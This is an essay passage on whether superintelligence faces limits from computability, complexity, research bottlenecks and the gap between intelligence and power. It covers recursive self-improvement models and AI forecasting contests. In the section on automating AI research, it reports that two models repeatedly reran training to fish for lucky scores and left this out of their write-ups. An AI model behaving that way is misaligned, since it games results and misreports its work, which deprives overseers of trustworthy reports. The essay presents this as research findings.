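To prove this, suppose a program called Oracle always correctly determined whether a given program would stop on a given input. A second program, Contrary, could then take the text of any program and use Oracle to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If Oracle's answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if it is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, Oracle's answer is wrong either way, so Oracle cannot exist.

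The logician Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. If a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and a program could list them, some true statements about whole numbers do not follow from them. Adding one of these statements as an axiom settles that case, but others always remain.

These theorems are certain but easy to overrate. They rule out a single method that works for every case, but someone may still be able to settle a particular case. For example, people routinely prove that particular programs stop.

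An extension of Turing's result matters more for a chain of creation. It shows that no general test can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has some property that interests us, such as never giving a wrong answer. So a superintelligence could not have a test that worked on every possible successor. It would not need one, though, because it could restrict itself to designs about which it could prove what it wanted to know. It might then have to pass over more capable designs.

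### Problems that take too long

Most problems of practical interest have a method that would eventually solve them. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps a method needs grows as the problem gets larger. Its basic distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n² or n³ for a problem of size n, and faster growth, such as 2ⁿ.

Suppose a plan involves 1,000 yes-or-no choices and the only way to find the best plan is to try them all. There are about 10³⁰¹ combinations. The rough upper estimate for all the computing in the affectable universe was 10¹²³ operations, so no civilisation could finish. A quantum computer could cut the search to about 10¹⁵⁰ steps, the square root of the number of combinations, but that is still far too many. For such problems, finding a better method would help more than adding a galaxy full of computers.

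Theorists use two classes of problems to ask when better methods exist. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time, even if finding one is slow. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. An example is the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

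If P and NP are different, nobody, not even a superintelligence, can have a fast deterministic method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, as *10 quick takes about AGI* points out. Some writers draw a broader conclusion about AI from such results. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that "intelligence" has no technical definition and that computational hardness is a sounder basis for judging what AI can do.

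Gwern argues step by step against the strongest conclusion that people draw from computational hardness, which is that even a far better machine would change the world only a little. On this argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so anyone can solve only small ones. The machine would then solve only slightly larger problems than we can and gain only slightly more from doing so.

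The writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to machines that build better machines. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent as the team. That is 70% of its own level, so each later machine would be less intelligent than the one that designed it. Gwern objects that this assumes a fixed supply of computers, when the machine could acquire more or take longer. There is also no evidence for the square, which Naam chose as an illustration. Nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing minds grows.

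Gwern's main reply to the general argument is that NP-hardness describes the worst case, which most real problems are not. People have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. They also have a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.05% of the best possible length, which is good enough for any delivery company. Naam had cited protein folding as a very hard problem. AlphaFold later succeeded without solving the general problem, because it only has to handle proteins that exist in nature.

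Agents can also change the problem. Breaking a good code by calculation may be practically impossible, but Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency reads encrypted messages by stealing keys, tampering with computers while they are being shipped, and weakening encryption software before anyone uses it.

These replies defeat the claim that complexity keeps every intelligence near the human level, but they don't show that complexity never matters. In a discussion of Gwern's essay, lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, objected that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that chaotic systems often provide examples. Another hard problem is working out who would win a game of Go, and by how much, from a randomly chosen position. But a machine can beat every human at Go without being able to do that. The same commenter added that hardness results would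 not stop AI from killing us all.

Approximation has limits too. On his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture implies that, for a whole range of problems, it is NP-hard to get an approximation even slightly better than a standard method gives. So if P and NP are different, a good enough answer is sometimes as hard to find as the best one. This again applies to the worst case, which a company planning deliveries may never meet.

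### Proved limits and believed limits

Many supposed limits on computation are only guesses, even if nearly every expert shares them. For example, the multiplication method that children learn at school takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians believed for millennia that no method could be faster. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one in 1960.

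Others then improved on it, until David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven got down to about n log n steps in a 2021 paper. Most experts thought this was the limit. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated method that takes fewer steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that, unlike this result, most of the other surprising results in the same release "were at least supposed to be true".

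The new method saves a factor of log n raised to the power 2⁻¹⁸², which is barely distinguishable from 1 for any number anyone will ever multiply. Halving the work would require numbers with more digits than the affectable universe could store. Harvey still considers the improvement enormous by the standards of theory. A celebrated advance in 2007 saved a factor smaller than log log n, and any fixed positive power of log n eventually exceeds that as n grows.

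Something similar happened to the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and runs in every mobile phone and MRI scanner. Since 1965, the standard method has taken about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI's October release also included a slightly faster method, though *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) called it faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that about N times the square root of log N operations are both enough and necessary, as *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains.

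The proof covers "linear circuits", in which every operation multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. A method of some other kind might still do better. Within that model, there is now a proved limit in place of the one people had believed, and the two are not very far apart. At best, the new method saves a factor of the square root of log N, which is only between four and five for a million samples. Maier expects the standard method to remain in use, because real computers spend much of their time moving data, which the model leaves out.

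Also in October, OpenAI's models and Anthropic's each refuted a more important belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Theorists had derived many other limits from this assumption. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives its models' proof.

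Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, then calculated that OpenAI's method does better than trying every combination only for problems with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions, too many for any computer to hold in memory. So although a limit that theorists had relied on for years turned out to be false, nobody can yet solve any problem faster as a result. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that some of the ideas behind the October results will have practical value once people understand them.

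Experts may also have been too optimistic about how quickly matrices, or grids of numbers, can be multiplied. The obvious method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and many researchers conjectured that the exponent could come down to almost 2. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI claimed in November to have proved that the exponent cannot go below 9/4. If the proof is correct, no intelligence could find a method with an exponent close to 2.

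The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products of its entries. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that computing it with only addition and multiplication takes more than polynomially many operations. Theorists had long believed in this limit but could not prove it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that they have regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

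P versus NP is still open, so the argument that a superintelligence could never solve NP-hard problems quickly relies on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. This conjecture is much better supported than the n log n limit on multiplication was, because if it were false, thousands of important problems would all have to be easier than they look. Even then, the first fast method might be as useless in practice as the new one for 3-SAT.

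## How long would the indirect route take?

Some results will stay out of reach however long anyone works on them. The rest can be achieved eventually, but equal reach does not determine how long they would take, because a chain of creation can take ten years or ten million.

A delay of a million years would cost a civilisation almost none of the galaxies it could reach, but for people now alive, even a century matters a great deal. If a cure for ageing is possible, it is equally within humanity's reach whether it arrives in 2040 or in 2140. But about 60 million people die every year, and almost everyone alive today would be dead before the later date. (Whether this is a reason to hurry is a separate question, since haste has risks of its own.)

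People first have to build a machine that is far better at research than they are, and the machine then has to produce the result they want. A few slow steps in either stage can delay everything else.

### The slow steps set the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks. The researchers spend 95 of them reading, reasoning and writing, and the other five waiting for cells to grow. A machine that reads, reasons and writes a thousand times faster finishes that part in about 16 hours. The cells still take five weeks to grow, so the whole project takes a little over five weeks, which is 19.6 times faster.

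By Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. With p at 95%, thinking ten times faster makes the project 6.9 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it 16.8 times faster. Even instantaneous thought would make it only 20 times faster. But if thinking were a thousand times faster, halving the five-week wait would nearly double the project's speed-up, from 19.6 to 38.5.

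The formula assumes that the list of steps stays the same. A better researcher might design an experiment that needs one week instead of five, or learn from one experiment what others learn from ten. So the limit of 20 applies only to a particular plan, and a clever enough machine would look for another. It would have a strong incentive to do so, because at a million times human speed, a day spent waiting for a culture to grow would be equivalent to about 2,700 years of human thought.

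### Growth that feeds on itself

AI systems can also shorten the first part of the wait by helping to build their successors. Economists often model this feedback with the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A measures capability, k sets the pace, and r describes how strongly existing capability speeds up further improvement. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| r | Shape of growth | Capability after 1 year | After 10 years |
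|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than a straight line | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 0 | Straight line | 2 | 11 |
| ½ | Quadratic | 2.3 | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Infinite | – |

When r is between 0 and 1, capability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and when r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With r at 2, the first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many fit into a single year. On a graph, the curve rises past every finite height as it approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote.

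Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that r is well below 1 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, when the amount of research labour stays fixed. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. AI could change this, because making an AI program more efficient lets more copies of it do research on the same chips. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that r then becomes 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help (at most 1, because they duplicate one another's work) and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

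Such a small difference would be very hard to detect in advance. Ord warns that the outcome is extremely sensitive near the borderline, while the available measures of AI capability are rough and noisy.

### Why the length of each round matters

Improvement is continuous in the equation, so every gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and shows that whether a vertical asymptote is possible depends on it.

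If r = 2 again but the gains arrive only once a year, when a new model replaces the old one, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but capability never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for finite gains of any size, as long as every round lasts at least some fixed minimum time.

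An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date. Ord takes a faster case from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the next half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. When rounds shrink this quickly, adding even a single unit of capability per round would be enough for an asymptote.

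Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades, and improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is such a small part of the whole system that the gains would soon run out. If generations cannot get shorter than one month and each improves capability by 10%, the result is ordinary exponential growth, by a factor of about three a year.

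Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit using a number like the reproduction number of an infection. This number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. Money and chips speed up research, but in Burtsev's simplest model they do not change this number. The effect of an improvement can multiply by at most this number each cycle, so with a value of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it could grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many chips the developer bought.

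Capability may also hit a ceiling. Ord lists several, including the limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments. A system confined to our solar system has the energy of only one star. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks far short of the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge. Progress may also stall earlier because of some limitation in the AI that started the process.

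Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence, so different explosions might end at different levels. Two civilisations stuck below different ceilings would have different abilities until one of them found a way past its own. Bostrom's argument for equal reach requires both to get past their ceilings eventually, which the growth equations don't guarantee.

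Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of AI progress every year, along with many of the dangers. An asymptote is therefore not the main concern for people now alive.

### What could hold up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues model five inputs that could run short as AI takes over more of its own development. The first is human labour, if AI can do only some of the work, for instance because it lacks the taste to choose good research questions. The second is computing power for experiments. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, so many new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. The third and fourth are the computing power to run those researchers and to train the models they design. The fifth is data, since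 better models may need examples that nobody has collected.

AI will probably help with some parts of development much more than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. By the same arithmetic as in the cell-culture example, making one of them ten times cheaper cuts the total to 55% of what it was, but making it a million times cheaper still leaves about 50%. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process as well.

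Better AI earns more revenue, which can ease some of these bottlenecks by paying for more chips and data. That loop is slower and depends on other people's consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue with no growth in staff or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough estimate, the acceleration starts once each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and in a survey the company's engineers estimated that their own productivity had risen fourfold, or about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold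 rise.

The engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure is probably lower than 9%. But an average over more than a year hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been increasing. Their figure for algorithmic progress is from 2024, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the recent past than about 2027.

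### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a forecast in 2024 about what would happen after the first part of the wait. *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei guesses that five things would limit what it could do:

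- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much further than people already can.
- People get in the way, through clinical trial rules, slow-moving governments and reluctance to change their habits.
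- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. His main argument is that a few discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that people could often have made them earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

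Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, even though the average rate could be the same in both cases. The difference is that some delays cannot be shortened by running more projects at once. Ten times as many laboratories can complete ten times as many projects a year without completing any one of them sooner. A patient who is already ill needs one particular project to finish, so a tenfold rise in discoveries might shorten that patient's wait by much less than a factor of ten.

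It is debatable whether the period Amodei forecast has begun. He thought the AI system that would start it could arrive as early as 2026, and AI models now meet one of his criteria by proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

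### How fast is AI-driven research so far?

Mathematics has very few slow steps, because nobody has to grow anything and a computer can check a proof written in the Lean language. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that on 18 October 2026 its models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version was ready the next day. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean. Software is similar, because automatic tests can catch many mistakes immediately. Genewein and colleagues also mention that an AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

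Biology is different because a computer can do only part of the work by itself. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what it did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). The 21 hours may leave out some human work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that a team there had already made essentially the same finding and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. He thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Even if the 21 hours leave nothing out, they cover only the search. Finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory experiments, and decades passed between the discovery of the original CRISPR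 and its use.

Testing a drug on people takes longer still. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. On 9 September 2026, the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last large test before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The drug would have needed the same trial even if an AI had designed it in a second.

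AI research falls between mathematics and biology. Experiments run on computers, but they can take days and cost thousands of dollars, and a good result may be luck. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a method as good as a recent human one. The human method, SDPO, improves a language model after its main training by having it learn from its own mistakes. Epoch asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to beat a strong existing baseline with a new technique. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

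Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither write-up made this clear, so people had to check every result. If AI researchers produce work faster than people can check it, checking will limit the pace of research. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier.

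Another test used two unpublished papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most of the evidence for rapid progress comes from narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

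Agents do better on smaller pieces of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when the company's researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% of them without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the results varied by task, with agents succeeding at 79% of the tasks that involved watching over training runs but failing at 75% of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Researchers presumably give agents the tasks they think an agent can manage, so the success rate across all the researchers' work may be lower.

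Suppose, generously, that agents could take over 46% of all the work in a project and do it instantly. The project would be only about 1.9 times faster. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own figures in an earlier post, from September. It writes that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with measures such as the amount of code its researchers write.

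Measuring the speed-up directly requires a fixed task and a comparison group. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The task was easy to score and needed little judgement about what was worth doing, so the gain on a whole research project could be much smaller.

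People who work on the problem disagree about how soon AI could do all of this alone. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Cunningham and colleagues quote two forecasts. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a 2025 survey, experts gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. If the system Clark describes arrived at the end of 2028, rentosertib would still be eight to twenty months from approval, by its lead investigator's estimate.

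## Does greater intelligence bring the power to act on it?

A system that could build its own successor would do nearly all of that work inside computers. Most of the results people want are changes outside computers, in bodies, factories and governments. Bostrom's argument about reach therefore depends on a link between intelligence and the power to change the world. He thinks this link is strong, but some of his critics think it is the weakest part of his case.

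### From apes to actuators

Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth mainly to our brains, which have a slightly wider set of faculties than those of other animals (p. 91). The extra faculties let people pass on culture more efficiently, so knowledge and technology build up over generations. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on us than on them, and Bostrom expects our fate to depend on a superintelligence in the same way (p. vii).

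A system would not need every useful skill at the start. *Superintelligence 8* lists six that Bostrom considers especially important: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, influencing people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. A system that was excellent at AI research but very bad at influencing people could use its research skill to make itself better at influencing them. Bostrom compares this with the way each form of superintelligence could create the others (p. 99).

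Skills may not carry over so easily, though. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, defends Bostrom but treats this as an open question. Improvements in programming might spread quickly to physics and psychology, or those abilities might lag far behind. A program can test another program in seconds, but a program for understanding people must eventually be tested on people. Improvements will therefore probably spread more slowly to skills further from computing.

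The system also needs an actuator, which is any means of affecting the world outside it. Architects get cathedrals built by producing drawings, and a system could similarly affect the world through text on a screen. Text can contain designs, software and advice, and people who find these useful will act on them or pay for more. So a very simple actuator could be enough to start with, if the system could use its earnings to get better ones. But an architect's drawings work only because builders choose to follow them, and a system that starts with text also depends on other people, at least at first.

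### Elephants, mice and culture

*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, disputes the lesson from apes. Davis points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, and that the earlier growth brought no comparable power. A chimpanzee's brain is about a thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, but chimpanzees never got beyond simple tools. A human brain is only about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to surpass people as people surpass mice. Davis asks what would follow if the gap were more like the one between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule it.

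A thousandfold increase did so little and a threefold one so much that size was probably not what mattered. Culture is the obvious alternative. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader argues that people 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours. Since their brains were much like modern ones, the reader concludes that the later gains must have come from writing, agriculture and other things people learned from one another. Another reader replies that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both could be right, because a change in the brain may have allowed people to accumulate culture, which then gave them most of their power. Researchers have proposed several candidates for this change, including symbol use and the ability to share intentions.

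This reply answers Davis's puzzle, but it also weakens Bostrom's analogy. If humans became powerful by crossing one threshold, a machine could be much cleverer than we are without crossing another like it. But AI has advantages in passing on culture. A participant in the same discussion asks whether better transmission, with more bandwidth and better storage, would bring a further gain in power. People need about twenty years to absorb what a civilisation has taught them, while a copy of a trained AI model starts with everything the original learned.

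Davis also questions the value of speed. "All that running faster does is to save you time", he writes, since a slow machine can do whatever a fast one can if people are willing to wait. This is close to the argument for equal reach, but Davis uses it against Bostrom. MIRI replies that saving time is the advantage in question. It compares scientists who could think a million times faster than people to a traveller who goes back a thousand years with all of today's knowledge and technology. Such a traveller could plausibly become the richest and most powerful person alive.

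The comparison is a little too generous, because the traveller brings the technology along, while the fast scientists would have to build theirs. MIRI partly concedes this, noting that if a breakthrough needed a massive particle accelerator, construction might matter more than the speed of thought. Still, thinking faster doesn't require minds to cross another threshold in quality, so the elephant and the mouse are a poor guide to what speed could do.

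### Can thinking settle questions of fact?

The writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) argues that nobody could work out how the body ages by reading all the literature and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and someone must check against reality that the omission didn't matter.

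The history of astronomy supports Kelly, but it also shows how much thinking can do. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position on their first night of looking, and his calculation spared them a search of the whole sky. Le Verrier later used similar reasoning to attribute an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Both explanations fitted the data, so only observation could show which was right.

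So a superintelligence would still need telescopes, but it might need far fewer nights of observation. Kelly accepts that AI can speed up science by narrowing down what is worth testing. His argument refutes the idea that an intelligence could solve everything by pure thought, but Bostrom does not propose this. It also gives a good reason to expect delays while experiments run.

Kelly's other main objection is that intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, so he regards "smarter than humans" as meaningless. Bostrom's argument doesn't need a single scale. He writes that one could represent a mind's abilities in many dimensions instead (p. 273). Kelly doubts that one machine could ever be far ahead of people in nearly all of them, since no physical machine beats an average person at everything. But he accepts that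 machines as a class do beat an average person at everything, and a large collection of specialised AI systems could also count as a superintelligence.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no AI system could acquire new knowledge alone, however much computing power it had. Language models improved so quickly, he argues, because they absorbed knowledge that billions of people had built up over millennia by observing, testing and correcting one another. Now that the models have absorbed most of it, more training on the same material should bring diminishing returns. New knowledge requires interaction with the world, which he thinks people do best collectively, with the help of AI, satellites, microscopes and robots.

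This is a serious objection to claims about what an AI could do directly, from inside a data centre, but a weaker one to claims about indirect reach. No human scientist could do it alone either, and humanity got its instruments by building them. A machine that can design instruments and persuade, pay or program others to operate them is not confined to the data in its memory. Heylighen would need to show that people must always remain part of the process, but his evidence only covers how people have gained knowledge so far. For now, though, people own and run nearly all the instruments, so an AI's power to learn depends heavily on their cooperation.

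Heylighen also argues that intelligence has diminishing returns in open-ended situations. His example is an AI that tries to remove every obstacle to its plans. The possible obstacles would include rust, termites, earthquakes, software bugs and every person alive, and measures against one could make another worse. No agent could finish this task, but people landed on the Moon without finishing it. An agent has to deal only with the obstacles that are likely to stop it, and Heylighen himself credits language models with a learned sense of what is relevant.

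### Power as something people have through tools

A more radical criticism is that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for focusing on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Because AI is one of those tools, Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

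This makes the comparison fairer, since people normally work with tools, but it works only if they can make use of the help. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than accept its recommendations. The pair is then only as strong as the machine alone, and the person contributes only the decision whether to follow its advice. Their argument needs chess to be an exception. They think it is, because few real tasks reward fast calculation so heavily, and people can give those few, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, to narrow automatic tools.

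Their second argument, made in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), is that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, improving its code doesn't give a system a bank account, a pilot's licence or access to a hospital's records.

One reader of *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would close the stock markets before they tolerated this, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to turn up and sign on paper. If so, the AI would gain very little from being the best trader in the world, because its wealth would last only as long as other people honoured it.

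But the words "and should be" matter, because external limits hold only while people maintain them. People have reasons to relax them, since an AI with access to the hospital's records is more useful than one without. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the temptation to let AI handle larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the risk of serious errors to restrain it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, argues that they infer too much from the slow spread of earlier technologies, and suggests that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. So far, then, the external limits are evidence that people can keep intelligence from turning into power, but weaker evidence that they will.

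### Has AI overtaken people at forecasting?

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that in many areas most of the remaining error is due to chance, and that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance. They name two such areas, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. They make the testable prediction that AI will not be able to do meaningfully better at either than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools.

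The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the limit. In the follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limit they mean isn't biological, since better polls make better forecasts possible for everyone. They argue that enormous amounts of calculation add little accuracy in forecasting, unlike in chess, so a trained team with good data can get nearly all the accuracy possible.

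The most direct evidence comes from contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 contest, in which 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, answered 297 questions about future events, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus compared them with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores since 2024. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

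| Contest | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots have almost closed a large gap in about a year. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer contest, but professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

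ForecastBench, a separate test, gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that employs superforecasters, objects that this compares improving machines with humans' past performance. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where both sides answered the same new questions.

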